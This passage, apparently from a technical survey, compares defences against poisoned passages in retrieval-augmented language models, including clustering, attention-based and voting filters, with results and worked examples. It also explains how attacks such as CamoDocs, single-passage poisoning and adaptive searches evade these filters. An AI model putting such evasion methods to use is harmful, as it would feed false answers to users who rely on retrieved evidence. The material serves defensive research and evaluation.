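Human readers also have trouble spotting these passages. In Qian's small study of 150 passages, reviewers judged that 78% of SilentRetrieval passages would probably survive a content review, compared with 12% of the gibberish passages from Zhong and colleagues' method. In a larger study of 600 documents, people flagged SilentRetrieval passages somewhat more often than clean ones, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p ≈ 0.064). Careful readers may notice a slight oddness, which a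 larger study could confirm. The reviewers were judging how suspicious the text looked rather than checking whether its claims were true.

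## Do embeddings and clustering find them?

Overlap and perplexity filters score one passage at a time. Other filters compare the embeddings of several passages, which tend to lie close together when an attacker plants them for the same question. These filters catch most PoisonedRAG passages, with or without the copied question. They do worse when the attacker spreads the embeddings apart or plants only one passage, and they can remove legitimate passages that agree with each other.

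### Why planted passages lie close together

The planted passages for one question all make the same false claim, and often come from the same prompt to the same language model. Clean results vary more. For a question about the Varn Bridge, one might cover the opening, another the tolls and a third the river.

In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) checked this in 900 cases, each an attacked question, across three attacks and three datasets. In 896 cases, the poisoned passages were closer to each other than to the clean ones. In 862, a clustering algorithm put all the retrieved poisoned passages into a single group.

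### TrustRAG

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, combine a clustering stage with a check against the language model's own knowledge. The clustering stage uses K-means, a standard algorithm, to divide the retrieved passages into two groups:

1. It picks two centre points and assigns each passage's embedding to the nearer one.
2. It moves each centre to the average of its group and reassigns the passages, until the groups stop changing.
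3. TrustRAG then measures how similar the passages within each group are, and removes a group that is too tight. The default limit is an average cosine similarity of 0.88.

Suppose the embeddings of five passages are arrows pointing at 10°, 12°, 15°, 60° and 95°. K-means puts the first three in one group and the last two in the other. The average cosine similarity is above 0.99 in the first group and 0.82 in the second, so TrustRAG removes the first three passages.

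K-means always makes two groups, so a lone poisoned passage can end up in a group with clean ones. To avoid deleting the clean passages too, TrustRAG also compares wording within a group, using a score called ROUGE-L:

- ROUGE-L(a, b) = 2 · LCS(a, b) / (|a| + |b|)

LCS is the longest common subsequence, as before, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two passages in words. "Maren Holt designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery" and "The lighthouse at Port Ellery was Maren Holt's design" share five words in order and score 10/17, or 0.59. The first sentence scores 0.22 against "Storms badly damaged Port Ellery's old wooden pier in 1903". A low score suggests a mixed group, so TrustRAG keeps the group for the next stage.

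In the knowledge check, the language model does three things:

1. It writes down what it knows about the question without looking at any documents.
2. It reads this text together with the remaining passages, groups the information that agrees, and discards whatever is irrelevant or seems malicious.
3. It compares its own knowledge with the documents and answers from whichever seems more reliable.

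The full system makes three model calls per question instead of one and takes a little over twice as long as an undefended system.

### RAGDefender

In *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, Kim, Lee and Koo (2025) describe RAGDefender, a filter that needs no extra model calls. It first estimates how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned, then decides which ones to remove.

For questions that a single passage can answer, RAGDefender divides the retrieved passages into two clusters by repeatedly merging the most similar ones. It then finds the most prominent terms across all the passages and counts how many passages contain more than half of those terms. If more than half of the passages do, RAGDefender uses the size of the larger cluster as its estimate of the number of poisoned passages. Otherwise it uses the size of the smaller one. For example, if ten passages form clusters of four and six,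 and seven passages contain more than half of the prominent terms, the estimate is six.

For questions that require combining facts, RAGDefender calculates each passage's mean and median similarity to the others. It then counts the passages whose mean and median are both above the overall level.

Let N be the estimate. RAGDefender then selects this many of the most similar pairs of passages:

- number of pairs = max(1, N(N − 1)/2)

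It ranks the passages by how often they appear in these pairs and how similar the pairs are, and removes the top N. If four poisoned passages are closer to each other than any other two passages are, the six most similar pairs are the pairs among those four.

Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender reduced the attack success rate on Natural Questions from 89% to 2% when Gemini was answering and poisoned passages outnumbered clean ones four to one.

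The first method always estimates that at least one passage is poisoned, even when nobody has attacked the system, because each of the two clusters contains at least one passage. If the estimate is one, RAGDefender looks only at the most similar pair of passages and removes one of the two. A lone poisoned passage has no other poisoned passage to resemble, so that pair will often be two clean passages.

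### Looking for one unusual passage

Another approach is to look for a single embedding far from the rest. Isolation Forest, a general method for finding outliers, cuts the data at random points and counts how many cuts it takes to separate each item from the others. Suppose four passages have the values 0.10, 0.12, 0.15 and 0.80 in one dimension. The first random cut between 0.10 and 0.80 has a 93% chance of separating the last passage from the others, so the method marks it as unusual.

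Jung and colleagues ran Isolation Forest on each question's five retrieved passages and always removed the two most unusual. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, CorruptRAG, which plants one passage, succeeded on 53% of questions, down from 86% under the loose perplexity filter described earlier. The success rate of the one-passage prompt injection fell from 64% to 50%. Jung and colleagues attribute these drops to the attacks' short templates, whose embeddings are easier to tell apart from those of clean passages.

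Isolation Forest barely affected the two attacks that plant ten passages. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions instead of 65%, and CamoDocs on 76% with either filter. When most of the retrieved passages are poisoned, the clean ones are the outliers. For example, if three of the five are poisoned, removing the two most unusual can leave the model with only poisoned passages.

Directional relative shift (DRS), from *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG* (2025), compares each passage with a sample of clean text instead of with the other retrieved passages. The embeddings of clean passages vary a lot in some directions and very little in others. If their standard deviation is 0.3 in one direction and 0.02 in another, a shift of 0.1 is unremarkable in the first but is five standard deviations in the second. DRS looks for large shifts in the directions where clean text hardly varies.

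Kumar and Sahaym found that their version of DRS missed 85.4% of PoisonedRAG's Natural Questions passages when they included the copied question and 93.0% when they didn't. It also removed about 15% of clean passages. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it missed 97.0% and 99.5%, which is worse than removing 5% of passages at random. It did better on their medical collection, where its AUROC was 0.882, but still missed 70% of the poison at its normal threshold. A fluent passage on the right subject doesn't look unusual by itself, so a test like this may have little to detect.

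DRS also needs a lot of clean text to set up. If the sample has fewer documents than the embedding has dimensions, some directions appear to have no variation. Kumar and Sahaym made this calibration mistake in their earlier draft, where they used only 199 documents for a 384-dimensional encoder and DRS removed 98.5% of the clean Natural Questions passages.

### Deleting the copied question

Clustering filters hold up much better than overlap filters when the attacker leaves out the question. Kumar and Sahaym ran the released code for RAGDefender and for TrustRAG's clustering stage on the sets described earlier, with five PoisonedRAG passages and five clean ones for each of 100 Natural Questions queries. One test used all ten passages, and the other used only the top five:

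| Filter and passages | Poison removed, question included | Poison removed, question deleted | Poison left per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG, all ten | 99.6% | 98.0% | 0.02 → 0.10 |
| TrustRAG, top five | 99.0% | 85.0% | 0.05 → 0.36 |
| RAGDefender, all ten | 88.4% | 83.0% | 0.58 → 0.85 |
| RAGDefender, top five | 71.4% | 59.6% | 1.37 → 0.97 |

With all ten passages, deleting the question from the poisoned ones makes little difference, because five texts making the same claim about the same subject are still similar without it. A cruder filter that removes only near-identical passages depends more on the question. In Kumar and Sahaym's main test, it missed 67.8% of the poisoned passages when they included the question and 98.9% when they didn't.

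The larger declines in the top-five tests come from retrieval. Deleting the question roughly halves the number of poisoned passages in the top five, and fewer passages form a weaker cluster, so each one is more likely to get past the filter. RAGDefender still leaves fewer poisoned passages per query, because fewer reach it.

TrustRAG's 99.0% is also less impressive than it looks, because the filter left the model with no passages for 84 of the 100 queries. Poisoned passages containing the copied question usually filled all five places. K-means presumably split them into two tight groups, and the filter removed both. This stops the attack, but the model then has to answer from memory. The ten-passage results suggest that a defender could reduce this problem by retrieving more passages before filtering.

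The false-positive rates were moderate. In both ten-passage tests, TrustRAG removed 12.2% of the clean passages, while RAGDefender removed 5.2% when the poison contained the question and 7.0% when it didn't. In the top-five tests, RAGDefender removed about 24% of the clean passages, but the figure for poison containing the question is based on only about 20 clean passages.

### Spreading the passages apart

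CamoDocs was designed to break up these clusters by changing words in the harmless half of each passage. Jung and colleagues built up the attack one step at a time and tested each version against both stages of TrustRAG, using Llama on HotpotQA:

| Version of the attack | ASR |
|---|---|
| False drafts only | 8.7% |
| Benign drafts added | 10.4% |
| Drafts split into chunks | 11.5% |
| Guided word changes added | 28.7% |
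| Coherence step added | 29.1% |

The false drafts probably had very little effect, since 8.7% is close to the 7.7% to 8.3% that older attacks reached against TrustRAG with ten passages each. Mixing in benign text hardly helped, and almost all of the gain came from the guided word changes. When Jung and colleagues changed the same number of words at random, the ASR was 16.3%, so disrupting the text accounts for only about a quarter of the gain over 11.5%.

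TrustRAG's fixed cosine similarity limit of 0.88 helps to explain the difference. The average similarity between CamoDocs passages, measured with TrustRAG's encoder, was 0.84 with guided changes and 0.90 with random ones. These are averages over many questions, so individual groups will fall on either side of the limit, but the guided changes seem to have moved a typical group just below it.

Much of TrustRAG's remaining protection probably comes from the knowledge check. Jung and colleagues also tested TrustRAG with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups passages only if they have enough close neighbours. It left 95% to 100% of the retrieved passages ungrouped and removed none of them. CamoDocs then succeeded on 37% to 39% of questions. If this version kept the knowledge check, as their description implies, the check alone cut the attack's success rate roughly in half from about 75%,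 and K-means clustering lowered it by only another eight to ten points.

How much spreading the embeddings weakens TrustRAG also varies by dataset and model. With Llama, CamoDocs succeeded against TrustRAG on 9.1% of Natural Questions queries and 15.6% of MS-MARCO queries, only about three points more than PoisonedRAG on each. On HotpotQA, it succeeded on 23.9% of queries with GPT-5.4-mini but 8.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5.

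An attacker can't easily combine this method with a copied question. When Jung and colleagues put the question in front of the CamoDocs passages, the attack success rate against TrustRAG with Llama on HotpotQA fell from 29.1% to 10.4%. The shared question makes the passages' embeddings more similar again, so an attacker facing a clustering defense has another reason to leave it out.

### A single passage

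A clustering filter has nothing to find if the attacker plants only one passage. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on PoisonedRAG with different numbers of poisoned passages among the five that the model would read. These are the ASRs for Llama on Natural Questions:

| Poisoned passages | No defence | Clustering only | Clustering and knowledge check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 2% | 1% |
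| 3 | 97% | 3% | 1% |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 6% | 2% |

Clustering stops nearly all the attacks with two or three poisoned passages but only about a third of those with one. With GPT-4o, it helped even less against a single passage, reducing the attack success rate only from 39% to 35%. Attacks with four poisoned passages succeed more often than those with two or three, possibly because K-means sometimes groups one of the four with the only clean passage and TrustRAG keeps the mixed group.

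With only one planted passage, then, most of the protection comes from the knowledge check, which lowered the ASR to 9% with Llama and 4% with GPT-4o. But even with no documents, Llama answered 70% of the Natural Questions queries correctly and GPT-4o answered 76%. The results don't show how well the check works on subjects the model can't answer questions about without documents.

Planting more passages can make the attack less successful. Jung and colleagues found that CorruptRAG succeeded against TrustRAG on 30.0% of HotpotQA questions with one planted passage and 8.3% with ten. The extra copies formed a cluster that TrustRAG could remove.

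Jiao and colleagues' filter, GuardRAG, retrieves ten passages, drops near-duplicates, clusters the rest and removes at most one cluster, which must contain at least three passages. One or two planted passages can't trigger a removal unless clean passages fall into the same cluster.

### Honest passages that agree

Honest documents also cluster when they cover the same event or repeat the same well-established fact, so the evidence a reader would find most convincing can look like a coordinated attack.

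Jung and colleagues tested this with NeoQA, a collection of 1,440 news articles about invented events. A language model can't have learned about these events in training, so it needs the articles to answer. They asked Llama 1,157 questions that the articles could answer, with no poison in the collection, and compared the results with HotpotQA:

| No attack | NeoQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Passages removed by TrustRAG | 91.48% | 12.78% |
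| Accuracy without any documents | 3.28% | 37.20% |
| Accuracy with documents, no defence | 29.13% | 49.10% |
| Accuracy with documents and TrustRAG | 5.79% | 43.70% |

On NeoQA, TrustRAG removed nearly all the evidence, and accuracy fell almost to the model's level without documents. The articles come from only 12 fictional storylines, with about 120 articles per storyline, so the five retrieved for a question probably describe many of the same events.

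On HotpotQA, TrustRAG erased 5.4 of the 11.9 points of accuracy that retrieval had added, nearly half the benefit, even though it removed only about one passage in eight. The knowledge check may have caused part of the loss, since the model can prefer its own wrong answer to a correct document. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, by contrast, TrustRAG raised Llama's accuracy on clean HotpotQA data from 71% to 74%. They used a different test set-up, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

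Changing the similarity limit didn't fix TrustRAG's poor performance on NeoQA. At limits of 0.70 and below, it removed 97.93% of the clean passages. Even at 0.99, it removed 63.87%, and accuracy reached only 12.62%. That limit should affect only near-copies, so either many of the articles are almost identical or another part of the filter, such as the wording comparison, was also removing clean passages.

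TrustRAG did slightly less damage to accuracy when someone attacked the collection. With ten CamoDocs passages planted per question, it removed 55.19% of the retrieved passages, and accuracy was 9.08%. The scattered poisoned passages probably broke up some clusters of legitimate passages. But the attack succeeded on 23.25% of questions, so the model gave the attacker's answer more than twice as often as the correct one.

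NeoQA is an extreme case, with few articles and much repetition, but a company's files about a single product may be more like NeoQA than Wikipedia. The share of clean passages removed also varies widely among less artificial collections. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of TrustRAG's clustering stage, which removed 1.4% of clean medical passages, 14.7% of legal ones and 66.5% of financial ones. The financial figure could be so high because company reports often repeat the same phrases and layouts.

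GuardRAG addresses this problem by setting a distance limit for each question instead of using one fixed limit. It measures how far each passage is from its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances and puts the limit in the middle of the largest gap. If the distances are 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.60 and 0.70, the largest gap runs from 0.25 to 0.60, so the limit is 0.425. If this limit is above a preset ceiling, GuardRAG doesn't cluster the passages, because a loose limit would group ordinary ones together.

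Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG against black-box PoisonedRAG with five planted passages on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, where honest passages are less repetitive than in NeoQA. GuardRAG removed 95% to 100% of the retrieved poisoned passages and 3% to 10% of the honest ones, depending on the dataset. The ceiling would not protect a group of honest articles that are as close together as poisoned ones, because a tight group produces a low ceiling.

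## Does a passage's influence on the answer give it away?

A clustering filter has nothing to group when only one passage is poisoned, but that passage must still outweigh the others to change the answer. Some detectors therefore examine the language model's internal activity while it answers. They don't compare wording, so avoiding the query's wording shouldn't by itself hide a passage from them. They work best when one false passage competes with several unpoisoned ones that agree. If only one passage contains the correct answer, they can mistake that passage for an attack.

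### The Attention-Variance Filter

When a language model generates a token, it gives each earlier token a weight that controls how much that token contributes. These attention weights add up to 1. The model calculates many sets of them, because it has dozens of layers and each layer has several "heads" working in parallel.

Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Through the Stealth Lens*, turn these weights into a score for each passage. They average the weights over all layers and heads to get a table A, where A[i, j] is the weight that response token i gives to input token j. Then:

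- Score(x) = the sum of A[i, j] over all response tokens i and the α most heavily weighted tokens j in passage x
- NPAS(x) = 100 × Score(x) / (the total score of all the retrieved passages)

The Normalized Passage Attention Score (NPAS) is the percentage of the attention that a passage receives. Choudhary and colleagues set α, the limit on how many tokens count, to 5, 10 or no limit. They use attention as a stand-in for influence because it takes little compute to measure, and they don't claim that it measures what caused the answer.

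Their Attention-Variance Filter uses the score like this:

1. The software sorts the passages by attention. Models tend to give more weight to passages near the end of the prompt, and sorting reduces that effect.
2. It calculates each passage's NPAS and the variance of the scores.
3. If the variance is at or below a threshold, the filter stops. Otherwise it removes the passage with the highest NPAS and repeats step 2.
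4. It also stops once it has removed a preset share of the passages, the largest share the defender expects to be poisoned.

Suppose a system retrieves five passages about the Port Ellery lighthouse. The attacker's passage falsely names Maren Holt as the designer, and the other four name Ivo Lang. The model answers "Maren Holt". The false passage gets 48% of the attention, and the others get 15%, 13%, 12% and 12%. The variance of these shares is 197, above Choudhary and colleagues' threshold of 26.2, so the filter removes the false passage. The model then answers "Ivo Lang", with attention shares of 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%. The variance is now 2.5, below the threshold, so the filter stops.

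The threshold is one standard deviation above the mean of the variances in clean sets of retrieved passages. Choudhary and colleagues calculated it once, using Llama 2 and RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news. Their sets had ten passages, so a system that retrieves five would need its own threshold.

### How well it works

Choudhary and colleagues put one poisoned passage directly into each set of ten and allowed the filter to remove one. They used 100 questions per dataset. The table shows PoisonedRAG's attack success rate (ASR) without the filter and then with it, counting every token:

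| Questions and source | Mistral-7B | Llama 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Google Search | 23.4% → 8.6% | 17.2% → 6.6% | 26.6% → 9.2% |
| Natural Questions, Google Search | 9.2% → 4.0% | 5.8% → 3.6% | 5.2% → 1.6% |
| Natural Questions, Wikipedia | 50.4% → 12.4% | 48.0% → 25.8% | 34.6% → 5.4% |
| HotpotQA, Wikipedia | 75.0% → 13.6% | 65.6% → 28.6% | 58.4% → 11.4% |

The attack was much weaker with Google Search than with Wikipedia on Natural Questions, probably because more of Google's results contained the correct answer. Having more such results also helps the filter, which needs unpoisoned passages to receive some of the model's attention.

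The poisoned passages averaged about 370 to 390 characters in the Google tests, roughly twice the length of the clean ones, because Choudhary and colleagues repeated the false text to strengthen the attack. A longer passage can receive more attention in total because it has more tokens. But the filter stopped most of the attacks on RealtimeQA even when it counted only the five most heavily weighted tokens in each passage, so length can't be the whole explanation.

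With Llama 2 and Wikipedia, counting only five tokens worked better, lowering the attack success rate to about 17% on both datasets. But it also reduced clean accuracy by 9 points on HotpotQA and 12 on Natural Questions, whereas counting every token did not reduce it. With Google Search, counting every token reduced clean accuracy by 4 to 8 points, depending on the model and dataset.

The filter often removes passages even when there is no attack. Choudhary and colleagues count a false positive whenever it removes any passage from a clean set. At the standard threshold, that happened in 9% to 11% of sets for multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions, about 25% for ordinary RealtimeQA questions and 36% for Natural Questions. If the filter removed at most one passage in ten here too, it lost only 0.9% to 3.6% of all clean passages. But each lost passage had the largest share of attention in its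 set, so it may well have been the best evidence.

### Attacks designed to spread the attention

Choudhary and colleagues also tried to defeat their own filter. They started with a PoisonedRAG passage and used automated search methods, originally developed to get around models' safety training, to reduce this quantity:

- loss = (how unlikely the target answer is) + λ · (variance of the NPAS scores)

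The first term keeps the passage persuasive, and the second penalizes it for drawing an unusual share of the attention. The weight λ balances the two.

The adapted passages succeeded on an average of 22% of questions, ranging from 10% to 35% depending on the model, dataset and search method. Under the same filter and with the same two models, ordinary PoisonedRAG passages succeeded on 4% to 13%. The gap probably overstates what the search achieved, because Choudhary and colleagues favoured questions for the adaptive tests on which an earlier attack had already beaten the undefended system. Each adaptive test also used only 20 questions.

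The search took between 1.7 and 5.2 hours per question. It also required access to the model and to the clean passages that would appear beside the poisoned one, so a change in the search results could make the attack fail. Splitting the claim between two passages avoids most of this effort. Zhang and colleagues report that InceptionRAG, which splits claims this way, succeeded on 72.3% of Natural Questions queries despite the filter, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks.

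### D-SCAN

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Bites*, use attention to judge the whole set of retrieved documents. Their detector, D-SCAN, first calculates how much attention each document receives for its length:

- density(D) = (total attention from the response to D) / (number of tokens in D)

It converts the densities into shares, w, that add up to 1, and calculates their entropy:

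- H = −Σ w ln w

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, and five equal shares give ln 5, or 1.61. If the five lighthouse passages have the same length, their original shares of 48%, 15%, 13%, 12% and 12% give 1.41. Ren and colleagues call a drop of this kind attention collapse. A linear classifier adds up weighted values of entropy, variance and density, for whole documents and for individual tokens, and compares the total with a cut-off.

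They tested D-SCAN on three datasets of questions that require combining facts. Each clean set had five documents from Wikipedia, and each poisoned set had two of the five replaced with PoisonedRAG documents. The model answered every question ten times, because its answers vary. The AUROC was:

| Detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-SCAN, ten answers | 0.934 | 0.833 | 0.906 |
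| D-SCAN, one answer | 0.874 | 0.801 | 0.881 |
| D-SCAN without document features | 0.810 | 0.798 | 0.860 |
| D-SCAN without token features | 0.862 | 0.746 | 0.867 |
| RevPRAG | 0.753 | 0.713 | 0.741 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that attention across documents is the dominant signal. Their results support this on 2Wiki, but the token features mattered more on HotpotQA. Dividing by length may also help D-SCAN here, since PoisonedRAG's passages are usually much shorter than Wikipedia's.

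Ren and colleagues also tested a much simpler detector, asking several language models directly whether a set was poisoned. Qwen2.5-7B came within 0.02 of D-SCAN's F1 score on every dataset. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of poisoned sets caught. D-SCAN's AUROC was still 0.04 to 0.08 higher. Larger Qwen models did worse than the 7B version, and Llama-3.1-8B was barely better than chance, so a defender would have to test the particular model.

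D-SCAN also detected attacks that failed to change the answer, although it did better on successful ones. Ren and colleagues found that when the documents were poisoned, the model assigned higher probabilities to its words and its ten answers agreed more closely, so checking the model's confidence instead would not have worked.

### RevPRAG

*RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) uses activations, the numbers that a model calculates at each layer as it processes text. It records those of the last token in the prompt, just before the answer begins. A neural network of a type developed for image recognition then turns these numbers into an embedding.

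Tan and colleagues train the network on groups of three examples: an anchor a, another example p of the same kind, and an example n of the opposite kind. The loss is:

- L = max(distance(a, p) − distance(a, n) + margin, 0)

If the two distances are 0.5 and 0.9 and the margin is 1, the loss is 0.6. Training reduces the loss by moving examples of the same kind closer together and the two kinds further apart. To classify a new answer, RevPRAG finds the closest of 100 labelled examples and copies its label.

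The detector caught 97.0% to 99.9% of poisoned answers and wrongly flagged 0.1% to 7.0% of correct ones in tests on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO with five language models. It did about as well when only one of the five retrieved texts was poisoned.

RevPRAG did much worse in Ren and colleagues' test. With Llama3-8B on HotpotQA, they measured an AUROC of 0.713, while Tan and colleagues' own error rates imply one above 0.95. The choice of examples may explain much of the gap. Tan and colleagues' clean examples are all correct answers and their poisoned examples are all successful attacks, so the network could learn partly to tell right answers from wrong ones. Ren and colleagues also included failed attacks, and some of the clean answers in their test were presumably wrong.

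### When the honest passage dominates

Attention shows which passages the model used to answer, and a useful passage can get far more of it than the others, just as a false one can. Suppose one of the five lighthouse passages correctly credits Lang, and the other four are about the harbour and don't name a designer. The model answers "Ivo Lang", and the true passage might get 48% of the attention. The variance is again 197, so the filter removes the only passage that supports the answer.

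Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume that at least two honest passages support the correct answer and that the honest passages agree. Either assumption may fail when the fact is obscure, which is also when a false passage has the fewest honest passages to compete with.

One of their comparisons suggests that, for PoisonedRAG, the attention filter detects little more than relevance. They had a reranker score the passages and removed the one it ranked first. Averaged over three models and three question sets, this left an attack success rate of 7.1%, almost the same as the attention filter's 6.8%. A defender couldn't use that rule, because it would delete the most relevant passage for every question. Against another attack, from *The RAG Paradox* (2025), the attention filter did much better than the reranker rule, with an average of 3.7% compared with 11.1%. That attack extracts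 relationships from real documents, negates them, shuffles the names and writes new documents from them.

D-SCAN could also raise false alarms on honest passages. The questions in all three of its test datasets need several documents, so attention should be spread out when no passage is poisoned. The lighthouse question needs only one document, and Ren and colleagues didn't test how often D-SCAN raises false alarms on questions like it.

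The opposite error occurs when several poisoned passages agree. If three of the five passages credit Holt, the shares might be 24%, 23%, 22%, 16% and 15%. The variance is 14, so the filter keeps all five. In Choudhary and colleagues' tests on multiple-choice questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded 33% of the time when four of the ten passages were poisoned, compared with 7% to 13% when one was. They don't claim the filter protects against an attacker who controls a majority of the retrieved passages. CamoDocs plants ten passages per question, so it could easily reach a majority in a system that retrieves five.

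### Access, cost and transfer

Companies that sell access to language models usually don't expose attention weights or activations, so Tan and colleagues suggest that the providers run RevPRAG themselves. The attention filter can instead use a second model. In the GPT-4o tests, Mistral-7B supplied the attention scores and GPT-4o wrote the final answer. This protected GPT-4o about as well as the filter protected the open models, but the defender has to run an extra model.

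The attention filter can't score the passages until a model has answered, and it needs a new answer after each removal. D-SCAN's best results require ten answers, though it can work with one. RevPRAG adds only about two milliseconds per answer once the software has recorded the activations. Neither D-SCAN nor RevPRAG restores the correct answer by itself, so the system must withhold the response or find and remove the poisoned passages. Ren and colleagues say D-SCAN can identify the responsible document, but they report no accuracy for this.

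D-SCAN and RevPRAG also need examples of poisoned answers for training. For a new attack, Tan and colleagues propose collecting examples and retraining, which helps only after someone has noticed the attack. The attention filter needs only clean passages to set its threshold. When Choudhary and colleagues varied that threshold from 10 to 40, the attack success rate on multiple-choice questions changed little. But the same threshold produced very different false-positive rates across datasets, so a defender should still check it on their own collection.

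Of the three, the attention filter has the best evidence on poisoned passages that don't contain the query. Choudhary and colleagues' sample PoisonedRAG passage omits the question, while their prompt injections copy it word for word. With the filter, the average attack success rate was 6.8% for PoisonedRAG and 7.8% for the prompt injections, so omitting the question gave the attacker no clear advantage. However, Choudhary and colleagues inserted these passages into the results by hand, so the retriever didn't have to select them.

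Ren and colleagues also inserted their PoisonedRAG documents by hand, but don't say whether those contained the question. Tan and colleagues tested RevPRAG on PoisonedRAG, on Zhong and colleagues' gibberish passages and on GARAG, an attack that makes small changes such as typos. The last two attacks don't rely on a copied question, but they don't produce fluent false passages either, so RevPRAG's performance on camouflaged text is unknown. None of the three teams tested CamoDocs or SilentRetrieval. SilentRetrieval plants only one passage per question, so the attention filter should have a reasonable chance of catching it when the other retrieved passages agree on the correct answer.

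## Can other passages or the source expose a false claim?

Some defences check whether the other retrieved passages support a claim. These checks don't depend on the claim's wording, so an attacker gains no direct advantage by avoiding the question's words. They fail when the false passages outnumber the true ones that address the question, and they can reject a true statement because it is new. A record of who supplied each passage could help with both problems, but few experiments have measured how much.

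### Answering from each passage separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which stops one passage from affecting how the model reads another. Software divides the retrieved passages into groups, of one passage each in the simplest case. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant. The software then combines the answers.

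Suppose a system retrieves five passages for "Who designed the lighthouse at Port Ellery?" and takes a simple vote. The poisoned passages name Maren Holt, and the honest ones name Ivo Lang if they mention a designer at all:

| Poisoned | Honest, names Lang | Honest, no designer | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0 | Lang wins 3–2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Tie, 2–2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | Holt wins 2–1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | Holt wins 3–2 |

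An honest majority is therefore not enough. In the third row, three of the five passages are honest, but only one of them helps. According to Xiang and colleagues, useful honest passages must outnumber malicious ones.

For questions with a fixed set of possible answers, they also prove when an attack can't change the result. If an attacker adds k′ passages, these push the k′ lowest-ranked honest passages out of the top k. The software counts the votes of the k − k′ that remain. If the leading answer has a votes and the next has b, the leading answer is safe when:

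- a − b > k′

With two poisoned passages and three honest votes for Lang, the lead is 3, which is more than 2, so the guarantee holds. With three poisoned passages and two honest votes, the lead is 2, less than 3, so there is no guarantee. The proof covers any text the attacker might write, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. But the defender has to assume a value for k′, because they can't see how many of the retrieved passages are poisoned.

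Ordinary answers are harder to count, since "Lang" and "Ivo Lang drew up the plans" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG's keyword version extracts the important words from each answer and counts each word once per answer. It keeps the words whose count reaches a threshold:

- μ = min(α · n, β)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. If α is 0.5, β is 3 and all five passages produce an answer, μ is 2.5. With two poisoned passages, "Lang" has a count of 3 and is kept, while "Holt" has a count of 2 and is removed. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing any passages. A second version, meant for longer answers, adds up the probabilities that the separate groups give to each possible next word. If the totals for the top two words are too close, it uses the word the model would choose without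 documents.

Xiang and colleagues report that RobustRAG reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and prompt injection attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Kumar and Sahaym found the target question in only 0.2% of the PoisonedRAG-style passages released with RobustRAG, so this result doesn't depend on the passages copying the question. On RealtimeQA, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly when there was no attack and could guarantee a correct answer for 38%. Most tests allowed one poisoned passage in ten.

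### When poison fills the results

Jung and colleagues also tested RobustRAG on their system, which retrieves five passages. These are the attack success rates (ASRs) with Llama-3.1-8B:

| Attack | Planted per question | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CamoDocs | 10 | 53.1% | 25.3% | 20.4% |
| PoisonedRAG | 10 | 52.9% | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 1 | 50.5% | 29.5% | 20.4% |

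The overlap filter hardly affects CamoDocs, whose success rates under it were 75.2%, 40.4% and 27.7%. RobustRAG therefore stopped about a quarter to a third of the attacks that succeeded under the filter. Jung and colleagues explain that CamoDocs and PoisonedRAG passages often fill at least half of the five places, which violates the assumption behind RobustRAG's vote. CamoDocs does worse than PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, probably because fewer of its passages reach the top five.

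That explanation doesn't cover CorruptRAG, which plants only one passage and still succeeds on half of the HotpotQA questions. This may be because HotpotQA questions require combining facts, so a model reading one honest passage at a time may have to answer "I don't know". The poisoned passage states a complete answer by itself, so it can win the vote 1–0.

Larger groups would let the model combine facts but also give each poisoned passage more influence. If a system splits five passages into two pairs and one single passage, two poisoned passages can spoil two of the three groups.

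### A graph of contradictions

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, look for the largest set of passages that don't contradict each other:

1. A language model answers the question from each passage separately. The software drops passages that produce "I don't know".
2. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one statement supports or contradicts another, compares every pair of answers.
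3. The software draws a graph with a point for each passage and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other.
4. It finds the largest set of points with no lines between them. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages.
5. The language model answers from the full text of the passages in that set.

Suppose the passages ranked 1, 2 and 4 correctly name Lang, and those ranked 3 and 5 falsely name Holt. The graph has six lines, one for each pair of a Lang passage and a Holt passage. The largest set with no line between its members is {1, 2, 4}, so the method removes both false passages before the model writes the final answer. If the passage ranked 4 had also named Holt, the largest set would have been {3, 4, 5}, and the method would have removed both true passages.

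Checking every possible set is quick when k is small. Ten passages have 1,024 subsets and 20 have about a million, which a computer can check in milliseconds, much less time than the model calls take.

With an NLI model that never makes a mistake, Shen and colleagues prove that the method selects exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half are poisoned. For a fallible NLI model, they require that no more than a fifth are poisoned and that the error rates stay below these limits:

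- ε₁ < μ / m
- ε₂ < ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here, m is the number of honest passages, and e is about 2.718. ε₁ is how often the NLI model reports a contradiction between two honest answers, and ε₂ is how often it fails to report one between an honest answer and a poisoned one. The constant μ is between 0 and ½, and δ is between 0 and 1. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting a poisoned passage shrinks exponentially as k grows.

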